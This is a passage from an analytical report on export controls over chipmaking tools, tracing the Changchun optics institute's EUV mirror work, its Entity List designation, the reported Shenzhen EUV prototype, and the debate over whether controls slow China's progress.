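- **Servicing.** American staff of allied companies have been free of the US limits on servicing since November 2023, and their non-American colleagues were never subject to them.
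- **Components.** The US restriction on supplying Chinese toolmakers covers only goods under US control. Allied suppliers can sell many parts that are on no list.

The sponsors argue that China can exploit these gaps by buying from one ally what another refuses to sell, so that American companies lose the business and China still gets the equipment. The argument is strongest for components, because a project to build a Chinese EUV machine needs thousands of ordinary precision parts, few of which appear on any control list. It also has some force for servicing, because a sales ban does not cover the machines already in China, which need spare parts and skilled maintenance to keep their overlay within a few nanometres.

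The Dutch object to the bill on grounds of sovereignty and economic harm. The Netherlands has built its own licensing system since 2023, largely in line with US policy, and the bill would penalise it for reaching a different decision on a Dutch product. The commercial stakes are also much higher than in 2019. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Since none of those sales were EUV, they came largely from the DUV machines and services that the bill covers.

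A servicing ban would also have a downside for the United States. Foreign engineers inside Chinese factories are among the few outsiders who can see what the machines are doing, and BIS has relied on their presence. If they left, Chinese technicians would have to learn to maintain the machines alone, which matters to the debate over whether controls speed up Chinese toolmaking.

The bill's supporters have since scaled it back. They have also looked at adding it to the defence bill, since Congress passes that bill every year and often includes measures that would struggle to pass on their own.

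## What the controls changed for the Changchun institute

CIOMP had worked on EUV optics for some twenty years by the time ASML's licence expired in 2019, so the controls can't be the reason China has an EUV optics programme. They may have made the programme urgent, and they restrict what the institute can buy.

### What the institute had built by 2017

CIOMP began working on EUV and X-ray optics in the 1990s. By 2002 it had assembled China's first demonstration of EUV lithography, which Jin, Ma and colleagues (2002) describe in *极紫外投影光刻原理装置的集成研究*. Its laser hit a rotating copper target ten times a second, whereas ASML's machines hit about 50,000 tin droplets in the same time. Two mirrors shrank the pattern to a tenth of its size, on a field only 0.1 mm across. Both mirrors were spherical because the institute could not yet make aspheric ones accurately enough for EUV.

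The optics should have resolved 100 nm details but did not. Jin and colleagues blamed their interferometer, from the American company Zygo, which could not measure the mirrors well enough to guide the polishing. They were developing a more accurate one themselves.

In 2008 the Chinese government made EUV part of a national programme for chipmaking equipment. CIOMP led the project on key EUV technologies with six partner institutes and universities, and the project passed its acceptance review in 2017. The team had built a two-mirror projection system with a wavefront error below 0.75 nm and used it to print lines 32 nm wide. That error is under the 0.96 nm threshold for near-perfect optics, but Goldberg's team at Berkeley had measured 0.55 nm on a field of similar size in 2004, so by this measure CIOMP was more than a decade behind.

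*EUVL Activities in China*, a 2015 overview by Wang Xiangzhao, gives a much better figure, 0.23 nm, for a CIOMP system with a numerical aperture of 0.25 and a field of 0.5 by 0.3 mm, but doesn't say whether anybody had measured it. It is probably a design value, meaning the error that would remain if every mirror were perfect. The finished two-mirror system had an error up to three times as large. The better of the two methods the overview lists for testing mirror surfaces has an error of 0.1 nm. Errors of that size on two mirrors would add up to about 0.28 nm in the wavefront, so surface tests alone could hardly have confirmed 0.23 nm.

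If both figures describe the same system and the errors are independent, then making, coating and aligning the mirrors could have added about 0.7 nm to the design's 0.23 nm. CIOMP's main difficulty was manufacturing and measurement.

The small field of CIOMP's system is just as important. It covers 0.15 square millimetres, while a production machine prints a field of 858 square millimetres, so CIOMP's system would need about 5,700 exposures to cover the same area. A two-mirror system forms a sharp image only near the centre of its field, and the errors grow towards the edge, so bigger mirrors alone would not solve the problem. Production machines use six aspheric mirrors, enough to cancel these errors along a thin arc, which the machine then sweeps across the field.

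CIOMP has designed such systems for years. *Optical system of extreme ultraviolet lithography* (Wang Liping, 2010) discussed a six-mirror system in the same year that ASML shipped its pre-production machine to Samsung. *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Objective Design Based on Grouping and Graphical User Interface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) presented a design with an error of 0.36 nm over an arc 26 mm long and 2 mm wide. *Design of off-axis multi-reflective optical system based on particle swarm optimization* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reduced the error to below 0.17 nm.

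These designs are on paper and would be hard to build. The most difficult mirror in the 2015 design departs from a sphere by up to 45 micrometres. To match the surface error of Zeiss's production mirrors, which is under 50 picometres, CIOMP would have to shape it accurately to about one part in a million of that departure.

Wang and colleagues attributed the scarcity of Chinese work on production optics to weak basic research and too little early funding. Jin Chunshui, who led the national project, also complained of a foreign technology blockade in 2017, two years before the licence lapsed. That same year, China began developing EUV optics with numerical apertures of 0.33 and 0.55, the same as in ASML's machines. At the acceptance review, the institute's director asked the state for continuous and stable support.

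### A customer with nowhere else to go

The Dutch decision most directly affected CIOMP's potential customers. As long as Chinese chipmakers could hope to buy from ASML, a Chinese EUV machine had to compete with the best in the world. Now that they can't, it only has to be better than exposing the same layer several times on an immersion DUV machine, which is a much easier standard to meet.

The timing of China's lithography push is consistent with a response to the export controls. Beijing began putting substantial resources into lithography after the 2019 block, according to Asia Times, although inefficiency and corruption scandals weakened parts of the effort. Reuters describes a government initiative that was six years old in 2025 and a drive to recruit chip experts from abroad that began in 2019.

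However, the United States also put Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, on the Entity List in 2019. Huawei now coordinates much of the EUV work and would have wanted Chinese tools even if SMIC had received its machine, so the effects of the two restrictions cannot be separated by their dates alone.

DUV offers a rough comparison. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own immersion machines for limited commercial use. The state had been funding domestic DUV machines since 2002, even though Chinese chipmakers could buy ASML's immersion machines without a Dutch licence until September 2023. Beijing would therefore probably have kept funding EUV research without a ban, but the ban created customers who needed the results.

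### What the Entity List entry blocks

BIS added CIOMP to the Entity List on 6 January 2025. American suppliers now need a licence to sell the institute any goods subject to US export controls, including ordinary laboratory goods, and applications face a presumption of denial. The requirement also applies when a foreign company re-exports such goods to the institute or a Chinese dealer passes them on. Goods already in transit were exempt if they arrived by 5 February.

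The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) lists CIOMP in a group of seven Chinese organisations. BIS accuses them of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation. It also cites ties to activities such as developing hypersonic weapons and modelling weapons damage, but does not say which organisation did what. BIS is more specific about some companies in the same notice, accusing one of supplying the Chinese military with precision-guided missiles.

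The notice does not mention EUV. Lithography may still have played a part, since the group includes the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, which works on EUV light sources. But CIOMP's long record of military work is enough to explain the listing, and BIS gave no other reason.

The entry matters most for instruments and software, and CIOMP's papers show that it has relied on American products for both. The 2002 set-up included a Zygo interferometer, and Wang and colleagues used the optical design program CODE V and the mathematical software MATLAB for their six-mirror system. The institute can keep using what it has, but repairs, upgrades and renewed software licences are harder to get legally. Losing access to measuring equipment would hurt most, given that CIOMP had trouble measuring its 2002 mirrors.

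The damage is limited partly because the entry lacks the Footnote 5 mark, so CIOMP can still buy many foreign instruments with little American content if the seller's government allows it. The listing also came late. CIOMP had nearly thirty years before it to equip its laboratories, and the Shenzhen prototype was finished no more than months after it. The entry cannot have affected that machine much, though it may slow the work of improving it.

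### Salaries and grants

Two months after the listing, in March 2025, CIOMP advertised for lithography researchers with doctorates. According to Reuters, it offered "uncapped" salaries, research grants of up to 4 million yuan ($560,000) and personal subsidies of 1 million yuan ($140,000).

The offer shows that CIOMP had money and wanted people quickly, but not how many it hired or whether the listing prompted the call. The institute was also competing with other Chinese employers. The national drive that began in 2019 offered experts from abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan, plus help buying a home.

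Lin Nan is the best-known recruit. He left ASML in 2021 for the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Export controls on machines do not stop a retired engineer from taking a job in China. ASML relies on confidentiality clauses, which are hard to enforce abroad. The company won $845 million in damages from a former engineer in 2019, but he filed for bankruptcy and still works in Beijing.

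### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had finished building an EUV prototype early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The team included former ASML engineers working under false names. After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, the team had made its own many times larger.

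Nearly all of this comes from unnamed people, and the number behind each claim varies:

| Claim | Who told Reuters |
|---|---|
| The prototype generates EUV light but has made no working chips | Two people |
| CIOMP made the breakthrough that got the optical system working | One person |
| The team uses parts salvaged from older ASML machines | Two people |
| The team uses restricted parts from Nikon and Canon | One person and an additional source |
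| The government wants working chips by 2028 | Two people |
| 2030 is more realistic | People close to the project, number not given |

Most of the account seems to come from the same two people, so the rows do not independently confirm one another. Still, the claims about the optics fit CIOMP's published record. The two people said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because researchers have struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss.

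According to the single source, CIOMP integrated EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational, but the optics still need significant refinement. The source's description of the integration is vague. It could mean that CIOMP got light through the whole set of mirrors, which is far easier than forming an accurate image over a full field. Asia Times reported that Chinese media had separately named CIOMP as the supplier of optics for an EUV machine that Huawei was testing in Dongguan. This supports the account of the institute's role, though it is unclear whether the reports concern the same machine.

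The salvaged parts make CIOMP more important. Older ASML machines are mostly DUV machines, which can supply stages, sensors and mechanical parts, but their lenses are useless for EUV. Somebody in China therefore has to make EUV mirrors, unless the project has obtained them from abroad. Reuters also describes about 100 recent graduates taking apart and reassembling components from both DUV and EUV machines, so some EUV components may have reached Shenzhen.

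The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, criticised the Reuters report for relying on unnamed sources but, as Asia Times points out, did not deny that the laboratory exists.

### Chinese EUV in 2026

The most visible news of 2026 was a prototype EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, which the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed in October. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the company claims 90% domestic content and that mass production is three to five years away. The light source is not CIOMP's work, and it is not evidence of progress on the mirrors, which are a different part of the machine.

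ASML's EUV light source produced 250 watts in 2018, nearly seventeen times as much as a 15-watt source. At 15 watts, with equally good mirrors, ASML's machine would have processed perhaps ten wafers an hour instead of 125.

Other Chinese teams may be further ahead. Chinese media credit a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology with a source of about 100 watts, while ASML's sources can deliver close to 600, according to Asia Times. The Harbin source uses an electrical discharge as well as a laser, and some analysts think this method is hard to scale up. Lin's group uses a laser alone and has reported turning 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, against a commercial standard of 5.5%. A factory also needs a source that runs for months without coating the mirrors in tin.

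Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thought China's announcements of progress might be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, of Seoul National University, pointed to the pressure on state-backed projects to show results and attract funding.

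Ahn also noted that the South Korean company Esol could truthfully say it had built an EUV source and printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for commercial production. The same caution applies to CIOMP's 32 nm lines from 2017. But the experts were judging what China has made public, and the Shenzhen project is secret, so CIOMP could have improved its mirrors a good deal without publishing anything.

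The Shenzhen targets are ambitious. ASML took thirteen years to get from its first shipped prototypes to phones with EUV-made chips. The Chinese government allowed about three years from a working prototype to working chips, and people close to the project expect five. But the Chinese "aren't starting from zero", as Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis and a former ASML engineer, told Reuters. They can copy a design that ASML had to invent, and a working chip is an easier goal than a phone on sale.

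### Do the controls slow China down or speed it up?

ASML criticizes the MATCH Act's tighter bans, saying that a forced blockade would speed up the development of Chinese chipmaking equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The Global Times similarly claims that the controls have spurred innovation without slowing China at all.

Three people told Reuters the opposite: the restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

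Everyone involved has a stake. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales this year, and the Chinese government would like the US to conclude that controls don't work. Engineers on a late project may also find it convenient to blame foreign restrictions. But the three people admitted a weakness that the Chinese government prefers to deny, which makes their account somewhat more credible.

Both sides can be right because they are partly talking about different things: when China can make advanced chips in quantity, and when it can make its own EUV machines. Suppose, purely for illustration, that without the ban SMIC would have received its machine in 2019 and made chips with it by 2022, while a Chinese EUV machine would have arrived only in 2035. If, with the ban, the Chinese machine and the chips both arrive in 2030, the ban will have delayed the chips by eight years and brought the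 Chinese machine forward by five.

A ban on finished EUV machines protects Chinese toolmakers from their strongest competitor, much as a tariff would, while a ban on parts, instruments and software makes their work harder. CIOMP has faced both kinds of ban. The ban on finished machines probably brought it money and customers, and the ban on parts, instruments and software took away suppliers. ASML's argument is therefore strongest against bans on finished machines, and weaker against controls on what a Chinese toolmaker needs to build its own. The MATCH Act would impose some controls of both kinds.

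CIOMP's progress before 2019 is only a rough guide to how fast it would have moved without the ban, and so to how much the ban sped up its work. The institute took about fifteen years to get from its first demonstration to a good two-mirror system with a tiny field. At that pace, a production machine would have been a very long way off. But China had already started on production-scale optics in 2017, so some of the later progress would have come anyway.

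More money can buy polishing machines and hire engineers, but each mirror still has to go through many rounds of polishing and measuring. The best evidence that the extra effort had worked would be a measured wavefront error for a complete six-mirror system across its full field.
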